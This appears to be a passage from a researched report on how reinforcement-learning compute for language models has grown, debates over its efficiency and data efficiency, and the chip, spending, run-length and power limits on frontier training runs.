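Chip time divides differently than computation, because chips run further below their peak speed when a model writes one token at a time than when it learns from a finished rollout all at once. Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 per cent of peak speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 per cent in pre-training. If writing ran at 10 per cent of peak speed and learning at 30 per cent, each would take half of the chip time.

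R1-Zero's settings allow a rough check. DeepSeek limited rollouts to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and to 65,536 after that. If every rollout had reached the limit, the model would have written 2.1 × 10^11 tokens. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the total would be

2.1 × 10^11 tokens × 37 × 10^9 parameters × 8 ≈ 6 × 10^22 FLOP

That is about 2 per cent of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP that the usual rule gives for DeepSeek-V3's pre-training. The calculation leaves out the extra compute that long texts require, but most rollouts were probably much shorter than the limit. The share was larger in chip-hours. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) puts R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75 per cent of pre-training.

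An earlier estimate, in Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, was much too high. It put the reinforcement learning of the released DeepSeek-R1 at 6 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 20 per cent of pre-training, and assumed that the model had generated 2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek hadn't yet disclosed its settings. At 512 rollouts of 32,768 tokens per step, generating that many tokens would take about 119,000 steps, more than ten times as many as R1-Zero's whole training.

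### A growing share of training

At first, reinforcement learning used a tiny share of total training compute. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours and post-training (everything after pre-training) took 5,000.

OpenAI hasn't given absolute figures for the training compute of o1 or its successor, o3. At o3's launch, it showed a chart on which o3 had ten times o1's training compute. Epoch AI argues that the chart must cover only reinforcement learning, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart scored about 25 per cent on AIME with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with so little training in total could hardly have reached that score.

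The largest disclosed jump came in July 2025, when xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) announced reinforcement learning "at pretraining scale", with more than ten times the compute of any earlier run of its kind. A chart in the launch video showed about equal compute for reinforcement learning and pre-training. If the chart is accurate, Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for the whole model implies about 2.5 × 10^26 for reinforcement learning, thousands of times as much as R1-Zero had used half a year earlier. Cursor, which makes programming tools, reported in *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) that it had used 20 times as much reinforcement learning as for its previous model, and that post-training had taken more compute than pre-training the base model.

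| Model | Date | Share relative to pre-training | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 0.2% | Post-training, in chip-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | January 2025 | 3.75% | Reinforcement learning, in chip-hours |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (Nvidia) | 2025 | Under 1% | Reinforcement learning, in operations |
| Phi-4-reasoning (Microsoft) | 2025 | Under 0.01% | Reinforcement learning, in operations |
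| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About 100% | Reinforcement learning, from xAI's chart |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Over 10% | Post-training budget |
| Composer 1.5 (Cursor) | February 2026 | Over 100% | Post-training compute |

The growth has been uneven. Nvidia and Microsoft needed little reinforcement learning because they first trained their models on reasoning generated by other companies' models. Pre-training still took most of the chip-hours used to develop the open model *Olmo 3* (2025).

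While reinforcement learning used only a small share of training compute, developers could multiply it without adding much to the total. If it takes 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9 per cent. The next tenfold increase, from 10 to 100 per cent, raises it by 82 per cent, and the one after that makes the whole run 5.5 times as large. In 2025 Epoch AI therefore expected the rapid growth to end once reinforcement learning reached the scale of the largest training runs, perhaps by 2026, and to slow to the general rate of about 4× a year. xAI says it reached that scale in 2025.

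### One bit per rollout

Toby Ord considers reinforcement learning on language models a very inefficient use of compute. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), he compared how much information it provides with how much pre-training provides.

In pre-training, the model finds out after every token which one was right. Identifying one token among 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits, where a bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with even odds. Once a model knows how common each token is, about 11 bits remain, and a well-trained model can guess so much from context that the next token provides only about 3. In reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong scores, the model learns only at the end of a rollout whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability p, the score provides

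information = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result for a rollout carries 1 bit of information on average when the model's success rate is 50 per cent, 0.47 bits at 90 per cent and 0.08 at 99 per cent. Ord assumed rollouts of more than 10,000 tokens for hard mathematics problems and about a million for long programming tasks. At one bit per rollout, that is less than 0.0001 bits per token for the mathematics problems and about 0.000001 for the programming tasks, compared with 3 in pre-training.

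DeepSeek's figures make it possible to do the same calculation for a real model:

| | Pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 | Reinforcement learning of R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of feedback | 14.8 trillion tokens | 5.3 million rollouts |
| Information in each | About 3 bits | At most 1 bit |
| Total information | 5.5 terabytes | 0.67 megabytes |
| Chip-hours | 2.66 million | 100,000 |
| Information per chip-hour | 17 million bits | 53 bits |

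Each chip-hour of reinforcement learning provided about 1/300,000 as much information as a chip-hour of pre-training. R1-Zero's right-or-wrong scores would all fit on a floppy disk, yet training on them raised its AIME result fivefold. Information per token is therefore a poor guide to how much a model improves at the tasks it practises. The pre-trained model could already solve some of the problems, so it presumably only needed the scores to identify which of its ways of reasoning worked.

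Ord acknowledged that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that it may learn less in either pre-training or reinforcement learning. He also acknowledged that much of the text on the internet is hardly worth learning, while success at a task is nearly always relevant to that task. He suspected that the lack of information in reinforcement learning leads to a lack of breadth. Pre-training improved models at thousands of things that nobody had specifically asked for, and he expected fewer such improvements from reinforcement learning. DeepMind's Atari programs, for example, became superhuman at single games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another.

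### What OpenAI's curves imply

Ord found evidence of low returns in two charts that OpenAI published with o1. One showed the AIME score rising with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other showed it rising with the compute used for thinking, meaning the tokens the finished model writes before it answers. The compute axis in each chart was logarithmic and covered about a factor of 100, although OpenAI had removed the numbers.

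Ord, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, read the charts as follows. With 100 times as much thinking, the score rose from about 20 to 80 per cent, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. With 100 times as much reinforcement learning, it rose from about 33 to 66 per cent, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a rise of 60 points takes

60 ÷ 16.5 ≈ 3.6 factors of ten ≈ 4,300 times the compute

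Ord treated the slope as exactly half the other, which gave 10,000. A later OpenAI chart implies about 7,400, based on a rise in the score from about 26 to 88 per cent with 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. By any of these figures, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the score about as much as letting the model think three times as long.

That was still worthwhile at first, because longer thinking adds to the cost of every answer, while training happens once, and a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning cost little when it was 1 per cent of total training. Ord was concerned about what would happen once reinforcement learning used as much compute as pre-training. He estimated that another improvement like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, that would mean replacing every chip in xAI's data centre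 with five data centres, each as large as the original, and using five years of the world's electricity. In October 2025 he thought that one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 might be worthwhile, but that there would be no more cheap gains after that.

Ord's figure of a million comes from two rough conversions. He took 100 times as much pre-training to be worth 1,000 times as much thinking, then doubled the number of factors of ten, from three to six, to convert thinking into reinforcement learning. An error in either conversion changes the exponent, so it can change the result greatly. If reinforcement learning worked as well per factor of ten as thinking does, the result would be a thousand.

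Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that a few points on charts without numbers can't support such conclusions. It points out that the slope depends on the method. In Khatri and colleagues' tests, which were at a much smaller scale than o1, their recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's factor of 10,000 to 100. OpenAI also had little reason to use compute carefully when reinforcement learning was a small part of its costs.

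Epoch AI also argues that the cost of longer thinking falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used 43 million tokens to score about 27 per cent in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used 5 million to match it that December. GPT-5.2 cost more per token, so the cost of that score fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly 5× a year. This answers Ord's point about the cost of using a given capability, but not his point about the cost of reaching the next one.

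Later results are mixed. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series share one pre-trained model, GPT-4o. If so, post-training produced 18 months of progress in OpenAI's main products. Cursor reports that Composer 1.5 kept improving on the company's internal test as reinforcement learning grew, most of all on difficult tasks. *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* (Baronio, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the programming company Cognition made 100 times as much compute available for reinforcement learning. An early version of the resulting model scored 11 per cent higher than its predecessor on the programming test SWE-Bench Pro. That is a modest gain for so much compute, although the training run was still in progress.

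### S-shaped curves

Khatri and colleagues made a more controlled study of returns. They used over 400,000 chip-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems. Another 1,000 problems served as a test. They found that the success rate R followed an S-shaped curve as compute C increased:

R − R0 = (A − R0) ÷ (1 + (Cmid ÷ C)^B)

R0 is the success rate at the start and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. Cmid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises. Two values of B show the effect:

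| Compute | Share of possible gain, B = 1 | Share of possible gain, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| ½ Cmid | 33% | 20% |
| Cmid | 50% | 50% |
| 2 Cmid | 67% | 80% |
| 4 Cmid | 80% | 94% |
| 8 Cmid | 89% | 98% |

The gain from each doubling of compute first rises and then falls towards zero, whereas on the toy curve every doubling brought the same gain. In runs of 16,000 chip-hours, Khatri and colleagues' recipe, ScaleRL, had a B of about 2, which means that going from 20 to 80 per cent of the possible gain takes only four times the compute. That is far less than Ord's factor of 10,000, but the ceiling was only about 0.61, the test problems resembled the training problems, and the fits left out the slow early phase.

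A curve fitted with the formula to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. But the curve describes one model and one set of problems, so its ceiling doesn't limit what a developer can achieve with a larger model or new problems.

Calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, because the chips that generate rollouts and the chips that train on them had been computing slightly different probabilities. A different update formula, larger batches and longer rollouts also raised it. Increasing the limit on rollout length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens slowed early progress but led to a better final result, so a short trial would have favoured the lower limit.

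Other choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling. One was PipelineRL, which reduces the time chips are idle by sending new parameters to the chips that generate rollouts as soon as the parameters are ready, even in the middle of a rollout. The method of scaling rewards made little difference, and it did not matter whether a batch contained many problems with 8 rollouts each or fewer problems with 32 each.

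The division between ceiling and efficiency isn't strict. When Khatri and colleagues removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, most versions reached a similar ceiling and differed mainly in efficiency. For example, going back to an older update formula lowered B from 2.01 to 1.77, which, with the same Cmid, means using about 16 per cent more compute to reach 90 per cent of the possible gain.

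### Learning from fewer rollouts

The simplest way to save rollouts is to skip problems that teach the model nothing because every rollout gets the same score. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that all 16 rollouts get the same score is p^16 + (1 − p)^16. This is negligible at a success rate of 50 per cent, but 19 per cent at a success rate of 90 per cent and 85 per cent at 99 per cent. Very hard problems waste as many rollouts as very easy ones. *Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) tested the untrained model on problems from a collection of about 103,000 and kept only 4,555 of suitable difficulty.

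Such filtering uses some rollouts, and the right difficulty changes as the model improves. Khatri and colleagues permanently dropped any problem the model had solved at least 90 per cent of the time. This raised the performance ceiling in their tests, although in their summary they list the choice of problems among the factors that mainly affect efficiency.

Reusing rollouts could save a smaller share of the compute than in AlphaGo Zero, because writing them takes up less of the total. Even if rollouts could be reused indefinitely and stayed just as useful, operations would fall by only a quarter. Chip time would fall by half if writing runs at a third of the utilisation of learning. DeepSeek used each of R1-Zero's rollouts only once, but it wrote 8,192 at a time and divided them among 16 updates, so the model had changed 15 times before it learned from the last group. Outdated rollouts can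 make training unstable, so for DeepSeek-V3.2 the company ignored unsuccessful rollouts that the current model had become much less likely to write.

Denser feedback addresses Ord's complaint about information. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a language model judged how much progress an attempt had made, rather than only whether it succeeded. With this feedback, a robot-control system needed 1.8 times fewer training steps to reach the same success rate, but a language model learning to reason needed only about 1.1 times fewer. Both figures count training steps, so they leave out the compute used for judging.

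Partial credit can also help without a second model. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. Rewarding only exact answers gave the worst results in all three repetitions, even when the test counted only exact answers. After the same amount of training, the average score was 0.27 with that reward and 0.31 with the best one, up from 0.09 before training. Ord doubted that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from partial credit, and gains of this size are consistent with that.

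A model can learn much more per token by imitating a stronger model's solutions than by reinforcement learning, because it learns from every token instead of getting one score at the end. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning first learned from solutions by OpenAI's o3-mini and then needed only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP of reinforcement learning, by Epoch AI's estimate. Even a few examples can help with problems that a model almost never solves on its own. In *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Randomly Selected Few-Shot Guidance*, Yan, Schwing and Wang (2026) used only 128 demonstrations to match methods that used a full dataset of them.

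This saves the most for companies behind the frontier, because somebody has to train the stronger model first. For V3.2, DeepSeek trained the stronger models itself. It used large amounts of reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and programming, and then trained the final model on their solutions. That model performed almost as well as the specialists, and further reinforcement learning eliminated the difference.

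The largest saving in these experiments came from a better starting model. Khatri and colleagues found that a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model while using a sixth as much reinforcement learning compute. Rush similarly reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that a lower pre-training loss leads to better results after reinforcement learning. But the developer has to pay for the additional pre-training.

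Compute has grown by much more than any of these savings. xAI reports that better infrastructure and algorithms made Grok 4's training six times as efficient, and that it also increased the compute more than tenfold. As with KataGo, xAI used the saving to train a stronger model.

### Has data efficiency improved?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubts that data efficiency has improved much. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he argues that models have improved mainly because developers have given them more and better data. He regards reinforcement learning as a way of producing data: a developer uses compute to search for solutions that pass a checker, then trains the model to imitate them. This works only if the model already succeeds sometimes, so companies also pay experts in each field to write examples and design tasks. He puts the annual revenue of the industry that supplies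 this work at billions of dollars.

His most striking comparison is with people. By adulthood, a person has heard and read about 200 million tokens, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. Larger models do learn more from each token, but Patel calculates that this can't close the gap. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, an infinitely large model would reach the same loss as a compute-optimal one with

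(1 + β ÷ α)^(1/β)

times less data. The published constants give a factor of 8.5 and the corrected ones a factor of 7, while the gap is more than 100,000-fold.

Patel also says that models need hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task, whereas a student might practise a textbook problem once or twice. R1-Zero's training used only about 26 per task, but Khatri and colleagues' longest run used at least 290 per problem on average.

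The comparison with people shows how much room for improvement there is, but it doesn't show that learning methods haven't improved in recent years. Patel's evidence for that claim is that open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. He argues that competitors can copy data by collecting a model's answers but can't copy unpublished training tricks, so data must be the main cause of progress. This is weak evidence, because developers have published many of their methods, including GRPO, and competitors could have caught up by copying those.

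A better test is to change only the method and keep the model and the problems the same. Khatri and colleagues compared ScaleRL this way with recipes from DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Mistral and MiniMax, and ScaleRL reached the highest success rate. So methods have improved somewhat, independently of the data. But part of the gain came from correcting a numerical problem, and all the recipes were recent, so the comparison can't show how fast data efficiency has improved over several years. The 2026 experiments with denser feedback have the same limitation, and they used small models or narrow tasks.

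Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) is less pessimistic than Patel about the future, but it also says it is unclear how much the data efficiency of training has improved. Forethought argues that if AI systems took over AI research and rapidly improved the software without much new hardware, they wouldn't need a growing supply of data, because past software progress has reduced both the compute and the data needed to reach the same capability.

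Forethought expects two delays. Developers now improve their data largely by drawing on human experts, which will no longer work once AI systems are better than the experts. Models would also have to learn new techniques without the millions of human-written explanations and programs from which they learned the old ones. Forethought would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the time the process takes. It thinks they would slow every stage by about the same proportion, so progress could still accelerate.

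That conclusion depends on where past efficiency gains came from. Forethought considers it quite plausible that much of the gain came from better data, which is close to Patel's view. In that case, extrapolating the gains assumes that data will keep improving at the same rate after the supply of human data runs out. Forethought accepts that this makes earlier forecasts, including its own, too aggressive. Its claim that the slowdown would be the same at every stage also assumes that better data won't get harder to produce as models improve, which nobody has yet been able to test.

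Patel doesn't think low data efficiency makes training a bad investment. A person who had to read every public program before becoming a competent programmer would never repay the cost of the education, but a company can spread the cost of training a model over billions of sessions. Even very inefficient training can therefore be profitable for common tasks. He expects data efficiency to matter more in jobs where new problems arise every day, because developers can't prepare training data for them in advance.

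## How fast compute is growing now and what limits it

Reinforcement learning can now use as much compute as pre-training, so developers can't multiply its compute much further without enlarging the whole run. Epoch AI's November 2026 dashboard still puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at 5× a year since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90 per cent interval is 4× to 6× a year, or a doubling every 4.6 to 6 months. But this is an average over more than six years, and growth since early 2025 looks different.

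### The largest known run

In September 2026, the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of was still that of Grok 4, which was released in July 2025 and trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that Grok 3, released five months before Grok 4, used about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP. If the record had kept growing 5× a year after Grok 4, it would have reached about 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026 and would be on track for 5 × 10^27 by December. So either the largest runs stopped growing for a while, or companies have trained larger models whose compute outsiders can't estimate.

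The second possibility is hard to rule out. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed frontier models have been limited since early 2025, and the older data weren't very reliable either. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models that had probably taken at least 10^25 FLOP. It rated nine of its estimates as high-precision, 14 as low-precision and ten as speculative. None of the high-precision estimates was for a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Eight of the speculative entries had no figure, and were on the list only because the models performed well and their developers had enough chips.

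For several models, Epoch AI estimated training compute from test scores. On models whose training compute was known, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For GPT-4.5, it gave 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, but the middle of the ranges that Epoch AI assumed for the model's chips and training time gives about 2.7 × 10^26 at 40 per cent utilisation, four times as much. Test scores lead to an underestimate when a model scores badly for the compute used to train it. Estimates can also be too high. Anthropic said in December 2026 that public estimates of its training compute typically have been.

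The 5× trend is therefore reasonably well supported up to early 2025 and poorly supported after that. It also describes the largest models, which aren't always the best ones. Epoch AI pointed out in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models of the previous two and a half years had used less than three times GPT-4's compute. At 5× a year, compute would have grown 56-fold over that time.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

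OpenAI had trained each whole-numbered GPT model with roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP or more to continue that pattern. Instead, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, to general disappointment, and then released GPT-5 in August, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Journalists had already written that scaling had stopped working. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports two other explanations for the break in the pattern, a shortage of chips and the discovery of cheaper ways to improve a model.

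At the start of 2025, OpenAI probably had too few chips for a training run 100 times the size of GPT-4's. It reportedly trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An H100 is about three times as fast, so the larger run would have needed about 800,000 H100s for the same length of time. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips of all types. Even a smaller run, of 10^27 FLOP, would have occupied about half of them for three months, which he thought would have been irresponsible when OpenAI also needed chips for its users and experiments. Only xAI's Colossus was thought to be large enough for a run of that size at a single site. Other companies would have had to link several data centres, which is less efficient.

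Epoch AI gives more weight to the cheaper gains from post-training, the stages that follow pre-training. Until reasoning models appeared, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, at a hundredth of the cost. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, these methods also let a developer reach the same performance with a tenth of the pre-training compute. In its illustration, a model that would have taken $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now takes $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

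Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time to apply the new methods to GPT-4.5, or to a model of the same size. Post-training at a larger scale needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on a larger model, and suitable tasks, which people have to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and many people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. A smaller model is also cheaper to run, though Epoch AI wasn't sure how much this affected the decision.

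The shortage of chips explains why nobody announced a run of 10^27 FLOP in 2025, but not why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI had already managed a run of GPT-4.5's size and had more chips by the summer. A better explanation is that OpenAI could get gains with less compute by scaling up post-training. This also implies that the pause should be temporary, because scaling up post-training further would now add substantially to the total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but it no longer discloses enough about its largest models for outsiders to check this properly. Josh You didn't expect a pre-training run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027.

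### Companies' totals kept growing

Nothing similar happened to total computing. OpenAI's data centres had about 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more computing per watt, so OpenAI's computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold in two years, to the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Training Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which that many chips could supply in six days.

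OpenAI can't use its whole fleet for training. In 2025 it split its computing about evenly between research and serving users, after giving research the larger share in 2024. Even so, the shortage of early 2025 had eased considerably by the end of the year.

Spending has kept rising since then. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than the $8.95 billion that its computing had cost in the whole first half of the year. In all of 2023 it had spent $433 million. The growth rates compare as follows:

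| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× | 6 months |
| Capacity of the largest data centre, since August 2024 | 3.3× | 7 months |
| OpenAI's spending on compute | 3× | 7.6 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months |

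The two spending rows are in dollars. If a dollar bought 1.49 times as much computing each year, as the recent trend in chip prices suggests, Anthropic's 4× growth in spending would mean about 6× growth in operations, and OpenAI's 3× would mean about 4.5×. But these companies rent most of their chips, and Epoch AI reported in May that rental prices had risen by about 30 per cent this year, probably because of the companies' own demand. At least in the short run, wealthy buyers have therefore made computing more expensive, the opposite of what Carey's critic expected.

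The figure in the last row was about 6× in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 came into wide use. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect the wait for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### One site large enough

Chips working on the same training run have to keep exchanging results, so the size of the largest data centre matters for training. Epoch AI's list of record holders begins with a Google site that had about 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. Colossus reached 200,000 the following February, and by May 2026 a Meta site held the record with 760,000. The dashboard now lists Colossus 2, in Memphis, with 1.5 million.

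At 40 per cent utilisation, 1.5 million H100s would perform about 4.7 × 10^27 operations in 90 days. That is nearly ten times Grok 4's training compute, and almost exactly what the largest run would use in December 2026 if compute grew 5× a year from Grok 4. So at least one site has enough hardware for a run on the old trend. It is unclear whether anyone will use it for such a run, because the site's owner, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), shares it with Anthropic and the programming company Cursor.

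Known plans suggest that growth will slow. The largest planned site, Meta's Hyperion, should have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. Growth to that level from 1.5 million in November 2026 would be a doubling every 11 months instead of every seven. A larger site could still open by then, but gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so work on it would probably have to be under way already.

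### How long runs can outgrow the supply of chips

A run that grows 5× a year, when the capacity of new chips grows 2.5×, takes up twice as large a share of that capacity every year. The time until it hits some maximum share is

years left = log2(maximum share ÷ present share)

Training Grok 4 took 246 million chip-hours, about 0.2 per cent of what the AI chips sold in 2025 could provide in a year. Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier, so about 13 million were sold that year. Running for a full year, those 13 million would provide about 117 billion chip-hours.

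| Present share | Years to 2% | Years to 10% | Years to 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 3.3 | 5.6 | 9.0 |
| 1% | 1.0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |
| 5% | Already past | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| 10% | Already past | Already there | 3.3 |
| 25% | Already past | Already past | 2.0 |

The limit will probably come sooner than nine years, because no company will get every new chip in the world and use them all for one run. OpenAI had 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If a company with 10 per cent put a fifth of its year's computing into a single run, that run would use 2 per cent of the world's total, a share that Grok 4's successors would pass around the end of 2028. If the company divided its computing as OpenAI does, with half going to research and a tenth of that half to final runs, the maximum would be 0.5 per cent, which Grok 4's successors would reach 1.3 years after Grok 4.

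If sales keep growing 2.5× a year, all the chips ever sold have about 1.7 times the capacity of the latest year's, so counting older chips adds roughly nine months to the time the largest run takes to reach a given share of capacity. Each year in which the largest run doesn't grow while new capacity grows 2.5× adds 1.3 years. Over longer periods, the growth rate of the runs matters most. Going from 0.2 to 2 per cent of capacity takes 4.9 years if the runs grow 4× a year instead of 5×, and 2.6 years if they grow 6×.

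### The leading companies' share of the world's compute

The yearly doubling has two parts. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4× a year in 2024 and 2025, so

5 ÷ 2.5 = (5 ÷ 4) × (4 ÷ 2.5) = 1.25 × 1.6

To stay on the trend, training runs would need a share of the company's computing that grows 1.25 times each year, and the company would need a share of the world's new capacity that grows 1.6 times each year. Most of the strain therefore comes from the company's rising share of the world's chips. The company can decide on its own to shift chips from experiments to final runs, but it can increase its share of the world's chips only if other buyers' share falls.

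The largest AI developers could still take a larger share of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI's estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That is 38 per cent of the roughly 16 million then in operation if new chips take three months to install, or about half if they take six. The rest run recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and many other workloads.

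In an example from Epoch AI, the two leading companies together start with 20 per cent of the world's compute and quadruple their own every year, while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches around 80 per cent within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry, so for them to keep quadrupling their compute, the whole industry would have to quadruple its own. If a dollar bought 1.49 times as much compute each year, the industry's spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year, from about $1 trillion in 2027 to over $7 trillion by 2029. Epoch AI thinks this would be possible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. Otherwise growth in compute would slow, though Epoch AI, like Carey, doesn't expect it to stop.

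So far, revenue has grown fast enough to make money a less urgent constraint. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Such growth can't continue indefinitely. In the paper's naive extrapolation, frontier AI revenue growing 3× a year would match today's world economy in about six years. Some of the companies that build the data centres are already financially stretched. In June, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth would depend increasingly on borrowing.

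### Longer lead times

Larger projects also take longer. In a 2025 essay, Epoch AI estimated the lead time, from planning a project to using the result, for different levels of investment in compute:

| Investment | What the company has to do | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rent chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buy chips | About half a year |
| $3 billion | Build a data centre | 1 to 2 years |
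| $10 billion to $30 billion | Build a very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | Have a chip factory upgraded | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Have a new chip factory built | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. The essay argues that investors will expand in steps because they are unsure what larger models will earn, and will check the returns from each step before paying for the next. Longer lead times therefore mean longer waits between steps. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2× a year. At that rate, it would have $1 trillion worth around 2030, but the accumulated delays would push that to 2035.

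The one-year figure is approximate, since the essay also gives eight months and describes four as plausible. It mentions several ways to save time, such as applying for permits before the money arrives, and xAI built the first phase of Colossus in 122 days. The assumption that investors will wait is weaker. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a plan to invest $50 billion in infrastructure. Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt financing the plan, and lenders committed much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

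The lenders did want protection. About $34.5 billion was for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems, and the chip company Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stopped paying. The largest protected part pays 5.75 per cent interest, compared with 8.5 per cent for the unprotected part. The lenders also release the money in about 16 stages as the machines arrive, though they don't wait for proof that the models are profitable. The other $15.2 billion pays for five data centres that different developers are building at the same time, which avoids some of the delay of building one very large site.

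Spending on compute has sped up, although the essay predicted that growth would soon slow. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, while the essay's forecast was 2.2× growth. This is stronger evidence against the essay's timing than against its explanation for the slowdown, because nobody has yet had to wait for factories to be built to meet a $300 billion order.

### Run length

Training runs have been getting longer, and Epoch AI now estimates the growth at 1.4× a year since 2020. The practical limit of about nine months comes from a short calculation. Suppose a developer has a fixed release date and is stuck with the chips and methods available when training starts. Each year, a dollar of chips performs 1.35 times as many operations and better algorithms make each operation worth three times as much, so waiting a year makes training 1.35 × 3 = 4.05 times as productive. A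 run that lasts L years then achieves

useful compute ∝ L × 4.05^(−L)

This is largest when L = 1 ÷ ln 4.05 = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months, which is Epoch AI's median estimate. Faster progress shortens the best run. If algorithms improved 6× a year, the best run would last under six months.

On the current trend, frontier runs reach the limit in May 2027 (90 per cent interval: August 2025 to September 2029). If run length then stops growing and nothing else changes, growth in training compute falls from 5× to 5 ÷ 1.4 = 3.6× a year, a doubling every six and a half months. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several clusters. They can also add new chips in the middle of a run, so they are somewhat less constrained than the formula assumes.

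### Power

The power needed to train a frontier model has doubled every year, while training compute has grown about 4× a year, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*. Compute grew faster than power because, over the last ten years, chips became 12 times as energy-efficient, lower-precision arithmetic contributed another factor of 8, and longer training runs a factor of 4. Together, these factors multiply to 384, or about 1.8× a year.

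Of the three factors, run length is near its limit, and so is the move to lower precision, as Lohn and Musser warned. The third, energy efficiency, improved by 1.28× a year. If it alone kept improving, 4× annual growth in compute would require 3.1× as much power each year, and 5× growth would require 3.9×. Power could therefore become a tighter limit than its past growth suggests.

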